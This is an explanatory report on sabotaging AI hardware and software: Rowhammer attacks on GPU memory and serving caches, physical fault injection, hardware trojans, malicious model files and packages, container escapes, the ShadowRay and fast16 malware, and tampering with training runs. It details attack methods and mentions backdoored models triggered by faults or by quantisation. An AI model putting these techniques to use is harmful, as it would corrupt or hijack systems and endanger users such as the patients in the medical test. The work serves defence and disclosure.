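ECC stopped all the attacks before GPUThor because their flips were so sparse that two hardly ever landed close enough together to defeat it. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) overcame this sparsity by disturbing rows much harder between refreshes. They spent a day on each of four banks in an A4000, an A4500, an A5000 and an A6000, with ECC off, and recorded 72,000 to 377,000 flips per GB. The strongest attack on ordinary DDR4 memory reaches about 550,000. GPUThor took over a server with an A6000 in about one minute, compared with almost 22 hours using GPUHammer's method, most of which was spent looking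 for a suitable weak cell.

With this many flips, some share the same 16 bytes, which appears to be the unit that NVIDIA's code protects. The researchers counted 387 double flips and two triple ones. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the doubles and both triples. These counts come from the runs with ECC off, and so give an idea of what the code would have had to deal with. (NVIDIA doesn't publish its code. The researchers infer one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data, but eight check bits are one too few to guarantee detection of every double error in 128 bits, so the real design must either differ from this or miss some.)

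Three of the four cards were rented, and the provider gave the team no way to switch ECC on. All the tests with ECC on therefore come from one card, the team's own A6000. That card reported 94 uncorrectable errors in four banks, and it also changed one triple error to the wrong value without reporting a fault. Each uncorrectable error stopped every program on the card until someone reset the card.

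Lin and colleagues put the rate at about one such error an hour, which fits 94 errors in four runs of about a day each. CyberInsider (2026) and other press outlets reported that the card reset about once every two hours. At the paper's rate, if a cloud provider takes about 20 minutes to restore a server, the server would be down for nearly a quarter of the time. The card has eight spare rows in each bank and uses one up after each uncorrectable error. One bank had its ninth error within 18 hours, and the card then marked itself as due for replacement.

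The team also gained root access with ECC on. The triple error caused no crash, so they could proceed as in GPUBreach, even with the IOMMU on. The double errors did cause a crash, but only after about 10 milliseconds. The attacker's program could still use the corrupted page table during that time, which was long enough to take over the server if the IOMMU was off. The triple error and 26 of the 94 uncorrectable double errors fell in useful places. With both ECC and the IOMMU on, only the triple error was usable, out of 95 errors in total. A single usable error is enough for a takeover, but the preparatory search took about four days.

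ECC still makes it very hard to alter chosen weights directly. It corrects single-bit flips, and one silent triple-bit error in 1% of a card's memory gives an attacker almost no choice of where to corrupt memory. Against ECC, an attacker would do better to crash the card repeatedly, or to take over the server and change the weights from there.

Some press accounts claim more than the paper shows. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says the attack gained root access on all four cards with ECC enabled, and presents the 387 double flips as a result obtained with ECC on. Neither claim matches the paper. The article also repeats a report that the takeover can work on the A100, a data-centre GPU that companies used to train many earlier models, but Lin and colleagues did not test an A100. They note that it uses the same class of error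 correction, so a triple flip there would be just as dangerous, and that it can confine the damage from a double error to the program that hit it. Their takeover argument assumes a triple flip, which they have not shown can happen on the A100. The most similar card they tested, the A30, has the same chip design and HBM2 memory, and it showed no flips.

### Which kinds of memory have flipped

| Memory | Cards | Flips with GPUThor's methods |
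|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Yes, on all four |
| GDDR6 | RTX 3080 Mobile, A10, L4, L40, RTX Ada workstation cards | None |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | None |
| HBM2 | A30 | None |
| HBM3, GDDR7 | Not among the cards tested | Unknown |

The type of memory alone doesn't determine whether an attack will flip bits. The A10 has GDDR6 and belongs to the same generation as the A6000, yet it showed no flips. Lin and colleagues suggest that the other cards may have a different form of target row refresh, which a more elaborate attack might defeat, or may not be vulnerable at all. They searched only 1 GB on each of these cards, so they could have missed a few weak cells.

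In laboratory tests, other researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips outside any GPU after opening a row about 20,000 times. The four vulnerable GDDR6 cards needed between 12,000 and 16,000 openings. This difference is small, so the A30's good result may be due more to its protection than to sturdier memory cells.

The Next Web also reports that the team found no flips on GDDR7, but none of the cards listed in the paper use it. GDDR7 and HBM3 have a further layer of error correction inside the memory chip. Attackers have beaten a similar layer in DDR5, the current main memory in servers, so the researchers expect multiple flips to remain a danger in the newer GPU memories too. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has yet demonstrated a flip on such a card.

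The largest models run on data-centre GPUs with HBM, where Rowhammer remains unproven. Universities, small companies and cheaper cloud services are more exposed because they often use workstation cards, which are vulnerable to the attack.

### Targets other than the weights

Several attacks get round a hash check on the weights by leaving the weights alone.

In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues took over a card's memory and then looked for a way to damage every model at once. They found one in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of matrix routines, which is copied into GPU memory while a model runs. Replacing one branch instruction, which tells a program which of two paths to follow, cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1% and changed their running time by less than 7%. Such branches are rare. The team had first tried 1,000 random changes among more than 5,000 branches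 and found none that harmed all the models. They call the attack stealthy because users can't inspect the code in GPU memory. This hides the cause, but anyone who checked the answers would see that nearly all of them were wrong.

*JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks the server's main memory, not the GPU's. vLLM and similar programs compile parts of a model into faster routines that they reuse. Code on the CPU decides which routine to run and sends the work to the GPU. The researchers used Rowhammer to flip one bit in this code while it served four language models with 4 to 8 billion weights. Depending on the bit, the models either wrote gibberish or gave exactly the right answer but took 97 to 125 times as long.

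The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, since the compiler's source code is public and the same weak branches work across different models. But the attacker must run a program on the same physical machine, and that machine's memory must be vulnerable to Rowhammer. The attack got past two defences designed for language models. The slow version is especially hard for them to detect, because it leaves both the weights and the answers correct. An operator who monitors response times would notice the slowdown at once, though finding the flipped bit could take much longer.

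*BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) attacks the KV cache, which stores intermediate results. vLLM divides this cache into blocks and uses a table to record which blocks belong to which request. The attack changes an entry in the table so that one user's request reads a block belonging to someone else. If the attacker's own request reads a victim's block, the reply can reveal what the victim wrote. The attacker can also steer the answer to a victim's request by making it read the attacker's block.

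The team tested the second version on 248 medical questions and seven models. Depending on the model, between 5.2% and 41.1% of the altered answers recommended less urgent care than the original answer while still appearing to fit the question. Other language models judged the urgency and the fit, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but even the lowest would be serious in a medical service. The team reproduced both effects with physical Rowhammer flips in vLLM. An attacker can damage a table entry usefully much more easily than a weight, because almost any change sends the request to the wrong place. A fairly simple fix is for the software to check that a block belongs to the request before reading it. vLLM's developers confirmed the vulnerability a week after the team reported it and proposed a similar patch, which adds some work to every answer.

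### What NVIDIA and the cloud companies did

The University of Toronto team told NVIDIA about GPUHammer in January 2025. That July, The Hacker News (2025) reported, NVIDIA urged customers to turn on ECC and said the risk varied with the memory, the platform and its settings. ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory on these cards and can slow them by up to 10%, so not everyone turned it on. While working on GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. They reported the new attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice. Google paid them a $600 bounty, which suggests it did not consider the attack urgent.

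GPUThor led to new advice. The researchers reported the attack in April 2026 and kept it confidential until August, when NVIDIA published a new notice. OSG (2026), a network that shares computers among researchers, passed on the guidance to keep ECC on, combine it with the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reconsider which users share a GPU. NVIDIA also recommends its data-centre products where security matters more. It says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit a server takeover. GPUThor's results support "limit" better than "block", because the route through the triple error worked with the IOMMU on.

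Giving each customer a separate card removes the easiest way to reach someone else's model, but it doesn't protect the card from the programs that customer runs. The Next Web notes that a downloaded software package or an AI agent in a sandbox (a supposedly sealed-off environment) can also run code on the GPU. A user who can only type questions into a chatbot is in a much weaker position, because all of these attacks require control over what the processor executes.

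A driver update can't fully fix a problem in the memory itself. Lin and colleagues recommend codes that correct several errors at once, and memory that counts how often programs open every row instead of tracking only a short list of rows. Both would require new hardware. The team plans to release its attack code on 15 November 2026, when the vulnerable cards will still be in use.

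## What can be done to a chip by someone who can touch it or help to make it?

An attacker can carry out Rowhammer just by running a program, and error-correcting memory stops most of it. An attacker with physical access to the device can also briefly disturb the power, the clock or the wiring inside the chip, which can make the processor calculate wrongly even if every bit in memory is correct. Someone who helps to design or manufacture the chip can build the fault in.

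### A signal that misses the clock edge

A clock signal, which rises and falls at a steady rate, sets the pace of a processor. At each rising edge, small storage circuits called registers capture the values at their inputs and hold them until the next edge. In between, the signals pass through a chain of logic gates that might multiply a weight by an input and add the product to a running sum. The result has to reach the next register slightly before the edge:

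$$t_{\text{logic}} + t_{\text{setup}} \le T_{\text{clock}}$$

Here $t_{\text{logic}}$ is the time the signal takes to get through the gates, $t_{\text{setup}}$ is how long the register's input must be steady before the edge, and $T_{\text{clock}}$ is the time between edges. If the signal is late, the register captures an old or half-finished value, and the next step uses that value as if it were right.

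Designers keep the safety margin small because a larger one would slow the chip down. Suppose the clock ticks every 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and the slowest path needs 920. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so if a dip slows everything by 10%, that path takes 1,012 picoseconds and its signal arrives after the next tick. Shorter paths still finish in time. In a simple adder, carries travel from the lowest digit to the highest, so the highest digits settle last and are most likely to be wrong.

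A clock glitch causes the same failure by making a clock edge arrive early. An electromagnetic probe is a small coil held over the chip. A sudden current in the coil changes the magnetic field, which induces a voltage in the chip's wiring and can delay a signal or flip a stored bit. A laser can switch a single memory cell without delaying a signal, because its light frees electric charge in the silicon.

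Processors fetch their instructions through the same kinds of circuit, so a fault can also make a program skip a step. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack on the last stage of a classifier, where a short loop converts the score for each possible label into a probability. A clock glitch ended the loop after the first label, so the classifier chose that label for every input.

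*Artificial Neural Networks and Fault Injection Attacks* (Tajik and Ganji, 2020) ranks voltage, clock and electromagnetic methods as the cheapest ways to inject faults, and lasers as the most precise.

| Method | Precision | Equipment | Distance | Must the attacker open the chip's package? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage dip | Good control of when, little control of where | Inexpensive electronics | Wired contact, or a circuit on the same supply | No |
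| Clock glitch | Good control of when, little control of where | Inexpensive electronics | Wired contact with the clock | No |
| Electromagnetic probe | One region of the chip | Low-cost pulse generator and a positioning stage | Millimetres | No, though opening it improves precision |
| Laser | Down to chosen bits | Specialised laboratory instruments | A clear view of the silicon | Yes |

### Pulses on real devices

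Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, fired electromagnetic pulses at a USB stick that runs image classifiers. They removed the stick's casing but left the chip's package closed. After a long search for sensitive spots, they picked one and ran 256 trials on each of three networks. Each trial used a single pulse and 512 photographs.

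ResNet-50, the most accurate of the three, normally labelled 78% of the photographs correctly. The pulse had no measurable effect in 122 trials, reduced accuracy slightly in 7, and made the stick stop responding in 48. In the other 79 trials, or 31%, accuracy fell to 2–3% and stayed there until the researchers reloaded the model. Such collapses occurred in 18–31% of trials, depending on the network. The software gave no warning, because the stick kept returning answers as usual.

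Pulses fired while the stick was idle, with a model already loaded, caused collapses at similar rates, so checking the model only when it loads would miss the damage. The researchers could not tell whether it was to weights, instructions or settings, but reloading the model repaired it every time.

These rates apply to a spot the researchers already knew to be sensitive. When they fired at 2,750 random positions around the idle stick, only three pulses caused a clear collapse. They tested only one stick, and the sensitive spots on another might be elsewhere. In an earlier study that Hommes and colleagues cite, 21% of attempts caused errors on the same product, which suggests that the weakness isn't limited to one unit.

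The number format affects how much damage a pulse does, as it does for single bit flips. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, loaded pieces of four image classifiers into a 4 MB memory chip, fired one pulse at it, and ran the damaged networks on a separate computer. Each pulse corrupted roughly 6–8% of the bits on the chip. Networks with 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point weights lost almost all their accuracy, while an 8-bit version of VGG-11 stayed at around 70%, about its normal accuracy. This may be partly because the chip holds only 3% of VGG-11's roughly 133 million weights at one byte each. But the chip holds an even smaller share of a floating-point copy, so the difference between formats must come mainly from the huge or invalid numbers that a damaged exponent produces.

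Hommes and colleagues used a fault as the trigger for a backdoor. They trained a network to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a particular pattern appeared in its intermediate results, then produced the pattern with an electromagnetic pulse or a voltage dip while the network ran on a small ARM processor. The input picture contains no trigger, so defences that look for one there tend to miss the attack. But the attacker has to tamper with the model before it goes on the device and later get close enough to disturb the chip.

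The same paper lists 17 earlier physical fault experiments on neural-network hardware since 2018. They targeted small processors, programmable chips, a memory board and the Intel stick, but no data-centre GPUs. Most of the networks were also small. One early laser attack required 5 to 15 faults and worked less well as the researchers added neurons.

### A neighbour on the same power supply

Voltage attacks don't always require physical contact. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the customer can rewire by loading a file, and cloud companies rent them out for work that includes running neural networks. If two customers shared one FPGA, their circuits would be separate but would draw current through the same wiring. The voltage lost in that wiring is

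$$\Delta V = IR + L\,\frac{dI}{dt}$$

where $I$ is the current, $R$ the resistance of the wiring and $L$ its inductance, which resists changes in current. A tenant can load a circuit that does nothing except draw a great deal of power, and switch it on suddenly. Both terms rise, the voltage falls across the chip, and signals in the other tenant's circuits arrive late.

In *Deep-Dup*, Rakin, Luo and colleagues (2020) built such a shared chip and attacked the weights on their way from memory to the processor. The weights arrive in packets, one per clock tick. A well-timed voltage dip delays one packet so that the receiver reads it twice and misses the next, which replaces one group of weights with a copy of its neighbour. The attacker finds the most harmful packets by trial and error, using only sample inputs and the network's outputs. Corrupting 20 packets made ResNet-50 misclassify every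 picture of an ostrich in the test, and corrupting just one ruined MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones.

The effect was weaker in an attack without that choice of packets. In *DeepStrike*, Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021) measured the tiny voltage changes that a victim's network caused on a shared FPGA, used them to work out which layer was running, and disturbed that layer with voltage dips. A small digit-reading network scored 96% before the attack. Thousands of dips during its most sensitive layer reduced its accuracy by at most 14%.

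So far this threat has few real targets. Both teams built their own shared systems, and Rakin and Luo's paper notes that cloud companies at the time did not let more than one customer use an FPGA at once. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) still describes customers renting whole FPGAs, with "active interest" in sharing them.

GPUs have a related weakness, because software can change their voltage and clock speed. In *New Passive and Active Attacks on Deep Neural Networks in Medical Applications*, Gongye, Li and colleagues (2020) changed both while a GPU ran a network used to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The GPU made errors without reporting them, and the network became much less accurate. Operating systems normally reserve these settings for administrators, who could damage the model in easier ways.

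### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan has a trigger that detects a rare event and a payload that does the harm. For example, the trigger might check the numbers passing through the chip for a secret pattern, and the payload might flip the leading bit of certain weights whenever that pattern appears. Lee and colleagues list other payloads that rewire logic gates, leak information or drain a device's battery.

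Chip companies buy ready-made circuit blocks from other firms and combine them with their own, so a supplier could hide the trojan in a block. An employee or a compromised design program could add it before the design is final, and the factory could add it by altering the layout before printing the chip on silicon.

Factory tests mainly check for manufacturing defects, and run for a short time on each chip. If the trigger is a single pattern of $k$ bits, a random test has a $2^{-k}$ chance of setting it off. At a billion tests a second, trying every 32-bit pattern takes about four seconds, but trying every 64-bit pattern takes nearly 600 years. The trigger could also be a counter that goes off after months of operation. Nobody would then have to send the chip a secret pattern, but the attacker would have less control over when chips fail, since chips that have run for different lengths of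 time would fail on different days.

Researchers have published working designs for trojans that alter a network's weights or outputs. No one has publicly documented a trojan in a commercial AI chip, or the use of a laser, probe or glitch to sabotage an AI in service. For trojans, this lack of known cases is fairly weak evidence of safety, because a good one would stay hidden until someone used it. But putting one into a leading AI chip would require access to a closely guarded design or factory, and the attacker might wait years for the chip to reach its target.

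### Who has reason to bother

Tajik and Ganji point out that someone who buys a self-driving car gets unlimited time with the computer inside. The same is true of phones, security cameras and captured drones. But an attacker who only wants such a device to stop can cut its power or smash it. Breier and colleagues make the same point about attacks that only make a system unresponsive. Fault injection is worth the trouble when the attacker needs the device to seem to be working. A security camera that fails to recognise people until its next restart may be more useful to a burglar than a broken one, because somebody might replace the broken one.

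Even then, the attacker needs a few undisturbed minutes with the right device and must have practised on an identical one. A probe that works over millimetres cannot reach a moving car or a drone in flight, unless the attacker hid equipment inside the vehicle beforehand. A device's owner is a more likely threat, since owners have the time and may want to defeat a safety limit or copy the model's weights.

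An outsider has little reason to try these methods in a data centre, because they would first have to get past the guards. A technician already inside can do more damage by pulling out cables than by disturbing one GPU among thousands. High-bandwidth memory also sits in the same package as the processor, so there is no exposed connection between them to tap. A trojan is the exception, because it arrives inside hardware that the operator has bought and trusts. It could also be present in every replica of a service, so switching to another replica might not help.

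### Sensors, checks and spare chips

A sensor on the chip can detect voltage dips or irregular clock edges and stop the processor. Setting its sensitivity is difficult because neural networks also cause voltage changes each time a new layer starts. A very sensitive sensor would keep interrupting normal work, while a less sensitive one can miss short attacks. *FLARE* (2025) describes how an attacker can evade monitors designed to detect long disturbances by causing a brief one at the moment a customer's circuit is being assigned a location on a shared FPGA.

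Cloud companies can also inspect customers' FPGA designs and reject known power-wasting circuits. However, *Hacking the Fabric* (2024) lists several attacks that avoid the forbidden patterns, including one that uses memory collisions instead of a special circuit. The circuit in *DeepStrike* also passed the standard design checks. Renting each FPGA to one customer at a time prevents these attacks but leaves part of the chip unused.

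Checking the arithmetic works whatever caused the error. Before the network runs, the operator adds up the weights in each row of a layer's table to get $c_i = \sum_j W_{ij}$. The outputs of that layer must then satisfy

$$\sum_j y_j = \sum_i x_i c_i$$

apart from small rounding differences. If they don't, something has gone wrong. Fuller versions keep more sums, which show where the error is and allow the software to correct it. Gnad, Gotthard and colleagues, in *Reliability and Security of AI Hardware*, tested this kind of check on a GPU in a neutron beam, which causes random faults. It corrected about 60% of the silent errors in an object detector, and the authors warn that it can add more than 60% to the cost of running a large network. It also can't detect damaged weights if the software calculates the sums after the damage.

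ECC doesn't replace such checks, because it protects stored data and not the circuits that do the arithmetic. In the same beam tests, ECC reduced silent errors to between 10% and 40% of their previous rate, depending on the network, while crashes became more common.

For a device like the Intel stick, Kučerák and colleagues recommend a timer that restarts it when it stops responding, and regular tests on a few pictures with known answers. Both are cheap. The tests would catch most total collapses but often miss slight damage, which affected 16% of trials with VGG-11 when the pulse came while the network was running. To catch slight damage, the owner has to buy a second device to compare answers with, or two more so that disagreements can be settled by vote. Identical devices can still share a trojan and give the same wrong answer. Using chips from different makers reduces that risk, but engineers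 then have to adapt and test the network for each chip.

Looking for the trojan directly is harder. An inspector can remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph each one and reconstruct the circuit. This destroys the chip and can't establish for certain that the others in the batch are clean. It is also a lot of work, because a modern GPU has tens of billions of transistors or more. Comparing the photographs with the original design can reveal a circuit that the factory added, but not a trojan that came in a supplier's block, because the design already includes it.

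## How can an intruder sabotage the software that trains and runs AI?

Software is easier to tamper with than a chip's design, because AI companies build much of their systems from free programs that outsiders publish. An intruder who controls one of those programs can destroy a model, slow it down or make it calculate wrongly without physical access to the hardware.

### What each piece of software controls

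| Software | What it does | What an intruder in control of it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Holds the weights | Delete or encrypt it, change some weights, or sometimes run code when someone loads it |
| Open-source packages | Supply routines that training and serving programs use | Do anything those programs may do, including deleting files and changing the arithmetic |
| Container | Bundles a program with everything it needs to run | Damage that program only, unless the intruder escapes to the server |
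| Scheduler | Decides which job runs on which machine | Stop jobs, or start a program on every machine in the cluster |
| Serving program | Takes requests and returns answers | Refuse, delay or alter answers while the weights stay intact |
| Driver | Passes work from the operating system to the GPU | Crash or slow the GPU, or alter code and data on their way to it |
| Server-management firmware | Lets staff restart or reinstall a server remotely | Switch the server off, or put altered software on it |

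The management firmware runs on a small separate computer on the server's main board, so it works even when the operating system has crashed. An intruder who controls it can keep that control after staff wipe the disks and reinstall everything.

Deleting or encrypting files is quick but easy to notice. Criminals encrypt files to sell the victim the key, and a saboteur could encrypt them and throw the key away. The victim can recover if it has a copy that the intruder couldn't reach. Keeping such a copy of a finished model is cheap, since the weights of Llama-3.1-70B, for example, fit on a portable drive. A slowdown is harder to notice, and subtly altered results are harder still, but an intruder must know much more about the victim's software to alter results without being caught.

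### Files and packages that carry an intruder's code

A model's weights are numbers, but many models come in a format called pickle, which also stores instructions for rebuilding the data. A computer that loads the file follows those instructions, so an attacker can add one that starts another program. Smith and Ingram report that more than 100 malicious models were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a public library of models (which AI agents broke into in July 2026). Developers added safeguards, but malicious files that used the same weakness were still turning up a year later.

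Newer formats that store only numbers avoid the problem, but old files remain in use and libraries have to open them. Keras, a popular framework, introduced a safe mode that blocks hidden code. But Keras still loaded files from older versions without that protection, so even a user with up-to-date software could run an attacker's code.

An intruder can also get in through the packages that AI software depends on. In late 2022, test versions of PyTorch depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own download site. An attacker uploaded a different package with the same name to the main public site for Python software, and the standard installer downloaded that one instead. It collected usernames, network addresses and files and sent them to the attacker. The program was used to steal information, but it could also have deleted those files, since it ran with the permissions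 of whoever installed it.

### Out of the container, onto the server

Cloud companies often use containers to let several customers share a server. Programs in a container can access only that container's files, but all the containers use the server's operating system. The programs also need access to the GPU, which the NVIDIA Container Toolkit sets up.

*NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw that Wiz, a cloud-security company, discovered in NVIDIA's container toolkit in 2025. Whenever a container starts, the toolkit runs a short set-up program on the server with full privileges. That program took some of its settings from the container, and one of them could make it load code supplied by the container's author. The code then ran outside the container with complete control of the server. Wiz exploited the flaw with a three-line configuration file and one malicious library.

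An intruder could use that control to steal or manipulate the models of every other customer on the machine. NVIDIA warned of data tampering and denial of service, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. The flaw affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7. Wiz says managed AI services at all the major cloud providers use the toolkit, but it does not say how many servers were vulnerable. Keeping a server off the internet did not protect it, because the attack arrives inside a container that somebody chooses to run.

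Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025 through a hacking contest in Berlin. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July, and version 1.17.8 fixed the problem. On 18 July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws. Wiz had published its method only a day earlier, so the entry is little evidence of whether attackers used the flaw later. Wiz had found a similar escape in the same toolkit the year before, and it advises cloud companies not to rely on containers alone to separate customers.

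### ShadowRay

Criminals have exploited a weakness in Ray, an open-source scheduler that spreads AI work across many machines. Anyone who can reach Ray's control page can submit and run a job without a password. The developers designed Ray for closed networks where the owner trusts every user. Security catalogues list this behaviour as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022, but the developers consider it a design feature, so there is no fixed version.

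Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) report two campaigns against exposed Ray clusters in *ShadowRay 2.0*. Their employer, Oligo, sells protection for this kind of system. The first campaign began by late 2023 and became public in March 2024, after intruders had compromised thousands of servers. MITRE records that they stole computing power and exposed sensitive data. Oligo discovered the second campaign, by different attackers, in early November 2025, but it may have been running since September 2024, about 14 months earlier.

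Ray users kept exposing their servers to the internet despite the publicity. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 exposed servers in 2025, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The 2025 count includes some decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised.

The second group mainly mined cryptocurrency. It used Ray's scheduler to start its mining program on every machine in a cluster, limited the program to about 60% of the processors, and gave it names that looked like parts of the operating system. A scheduled task downloaded the malware again every 15 minutes, so it came back after being deleted. In one cluster of A100 GPUs, the miner appeared to be using 23.9 GB of GPU memory while Ray's control page showed the GPUs as idle. The group's scripts also killed rival miners and other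 programs that used more than a quarter of a processor's time, which often included the victims' own jobs.

GitLab, a site for sharing code, removed the attackers' account on 5 November. By 10 November they were using GitHub, a similar site, and when their files were removed a week later, they uploaded new ones the same day. The owner of a cluster can keep such intruders out by closing it off from the internet, but has to remove any malware already on it separately.

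These attackers made money from the machines, so they had a reason to keep them working. With the same access, a saboteur could have deleted a company's checkpoints or changed the training code on every machine at once.

### Fast16, which falsified calculations

The best-documented malware for silently falsifying calculations is fast16, which targeted engineering programs long before today's AI. Parts of it have build dates from June to August 2005. SentinelOne's *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (2026) gave the first public analysis of it in April.

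It consists mainly of a worm and a driver. The worm copies itself between Windows computers on the same network, using weak or default administrator passwords, and installs the driver. The driver sits between the disk and the computer's memory. As Windows reads a program from the disk, the driver compares the code with 101 rules and replaces certain instructions. The changes exist only in memory, so the file on the disk is unchanged.

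Symantec's *Fast16*, published in May, identified two of the targeted programs as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate car crashes and explosions. In LS-DYNA, one part of the malware acts only if the simulation uses certain models of high explosive and one of its quantities has risen to five times its starting value. It then waits until the simulated material reaches a density of 30 g/cm³. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and according to Symantec it can reach 30 only under the shock of an implosion bomb. From that point, the malware multiplies the stress in the material by a factor that falls in a straight line towards 1% at 60 g/cm³:

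$$f(\rho) = 1 - 0.99 \times \frac{\rho - 30}{30}$$

At 33 g/cm³, the factor is about 0.90. The simulated uranium resists compression less than real uranium would, so it shrinks further. Symantec saw this happen in a test. The user might then believe that a bomb design works when it doesn't. Someone simulating a car crash would see nothing wrong, because no part of a car comes near that density.

Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), a security researcher's analysis from April, supports this reading. It describes the same curve, with values left alone up to a threshold, a straight-line reduction above it, and then a constant. The researcher also found the numbers 5, 19, 48 and 60 in the malware but could not tell what most of them measured. They fit Symantec's explanation well, with 5 as a fivefold rise, 19 as the density of uranium, and 48 and 60 as two of the densities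 at which the reductions end.

Symantec's analysis of the code found that one part of fast16 cuts a result to 10% of its proper value, an error that an expert might well have noticed. This contradicts *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, a reply from the Chinese security company Antiy, which says that fast16 often changed only the fifth or sixth digit and relied on the errors accumulating.

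Somebody may have noticed that something was wrong. The 101 rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different version of the engineering software, and the attackers apparently added a group for an older version after one for a newer version. Symantec suggests that the engineers may have seen strange results and gone back to the older version, and that the attackers then targeted that version too. If this speculation is right, the victims suspected the program rather than an intruder.

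The obvious way to check a result would have been to repeat the calculation on another computer. SentinelOne points out that the worm would probably have infected that computer too, so both would have given the same wrong answer. A computer outside the network would have exposed the error. A computer on the network with antivirus software might have done so too, because fast16 did not install itself where it found any of 18 security products.

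For nearly ten years, a copy of the worm was on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. Only one of those programs flagged it, with limited confidence. The first public analysis came almost 21 years after the worm's build dates.

### Who made it, and against whom?

The code shows what fast16 does and which simulations it targets, but not who wrote it or for which country. The main clue to the author comes from a 2017 leak of hacking tools by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) describes the tools' owner as a state-sponsored group with suspected ties to the US National Security Agency. One leaked file lists drivers that the state-sponsored group's hackers might find on a victim's computer and should leave alone. Its entry for fast16 reads "Nothing to see here –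 carry on". This suggests that the hackers knew the malware and considered it friendly, so it could have been their own or an ally's.

Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls the malware "almost certainly state-sponsored, probably US in origin", and states as fact that it was used against Iran, though the evidence for that is weaker. SentinelOne cites public reports that Iranian scientists used LS-DYNA in research related to nuclear weapons, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs* calls Iran a "credible target". None of these analyses identifies an infected Iranian computer or a resulting faulty design.

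Antiy sees the publication itself as American psychological warfare. It also objects to the "five years" in SentinelOne's title. That figure counts from 2005 to 2010, when researchers discovered Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Attackers had planted an early version in 2007, so the gap is closer to the two years that Symantec gives.

### Could someone do this to a training run?

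Most AI developers use the same few frameworks and libraries, so an attacker would know roughly where the important arithmetic takes place. The altered matrix routine in GPUBreach ruined models so completely that the damage was obvious. Subtly damaging a model during training is harder, because training partly corrects its own errors.

Consider one weight near its best value, $w^*$, where the network's error is approximately

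$$L = L_{\min} + \frac{a}{2}(w - w^*)^2$$

Training moves the weight until the gradient, $a(w - w^*)$, is zero. If malware adds a small constant $b$ to every gradient, the weight settles where $a(w - w^*) + b = 0$. It is then off by $b/a$, and the network's error is higher by

$$\frac{b^2}{2a}$$

Running for another million steps would not increase this damage, and making $b$ ten times smaller would make the damage a hundred times smaller. A simulated explosion has no such pull towards the right answer, so a wrong pressure at one moment affects everything after it. This is only a rough guide, because the billions of weights in a real network influence one another and some have a very small $a$, but it suggests that tiny arithmetic errors are a poor way to spoil a model.

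Other changes would do more harm. An intruder could set the step size $\eta$ too large, so that the error jumps around or grows, or too small, so that the money runs out before the model has learned much. They could also slow the connections between GPUs or damage the checkpoints. Or they could alter the program that tests the model so that a weak model appears to score well, which would be the closest equivalent to infecting the second computer.

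Large training runs already fail several times a day, so one more crash would hardly attract attention. It would also do little damage, because the run would soon resume from its last checkpoint. To waste months of computing, a saboteur would have to cause frequent crashes or a lasting fault, and either is easier to notice.

People might still blame a sabotaged run's poor results on bad luck. Training runs also fail because of poor data, badly chosen settings and faulty chips, and nobody knows in advance exactly how good a new model should be. Developers can train small models to predict how well the large one should do, but a worse result only shows that something went wrong, without identifying the cause. Repeating the run is extremely expensive, and even without tampering, a repeat usually gives slightly different weights because GPUs may add numbers in a different order and round them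 differently.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of one of its models. It said reports that the interference had affected 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated. The intern already had the kind of access that an outsider would first have to steal.

Experiments cited by Smith and Ingram show that an attacker can also hide harmful behaviour in a finished model until it is quantised. A company that tested the model only before quantising it could miss the behaviour. Nobody appears to have publicly tested a fast16-style attack on a large training run.

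### What the defences miss

A digital signature lets the user check that a file is the one its publisher released. If PyTorch's users had required a valid signature or known hash for torchtriton, the installer would have rejected the fake package. But a signature can't show that the publisher's version is safe. Smith and Ingram describe faults in the build system of TensorFlow, another AI framework, that would have let an attacker produce malicious official releases. Checking the file's signature wouldn't have revealed fast16's changes either, because they existed only in memory.

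Reproducible builds help detect a compromised build system. Several people compile the same source code on separate machines and check that the resulting programs are identical, byte for byte. If one build machine has added something, its program will differ. This doesn't help if the malicious code is in the source that everyone compiles. It is also impractical for the weights of a large model, since checking them this way would mean repeating the whole training run.

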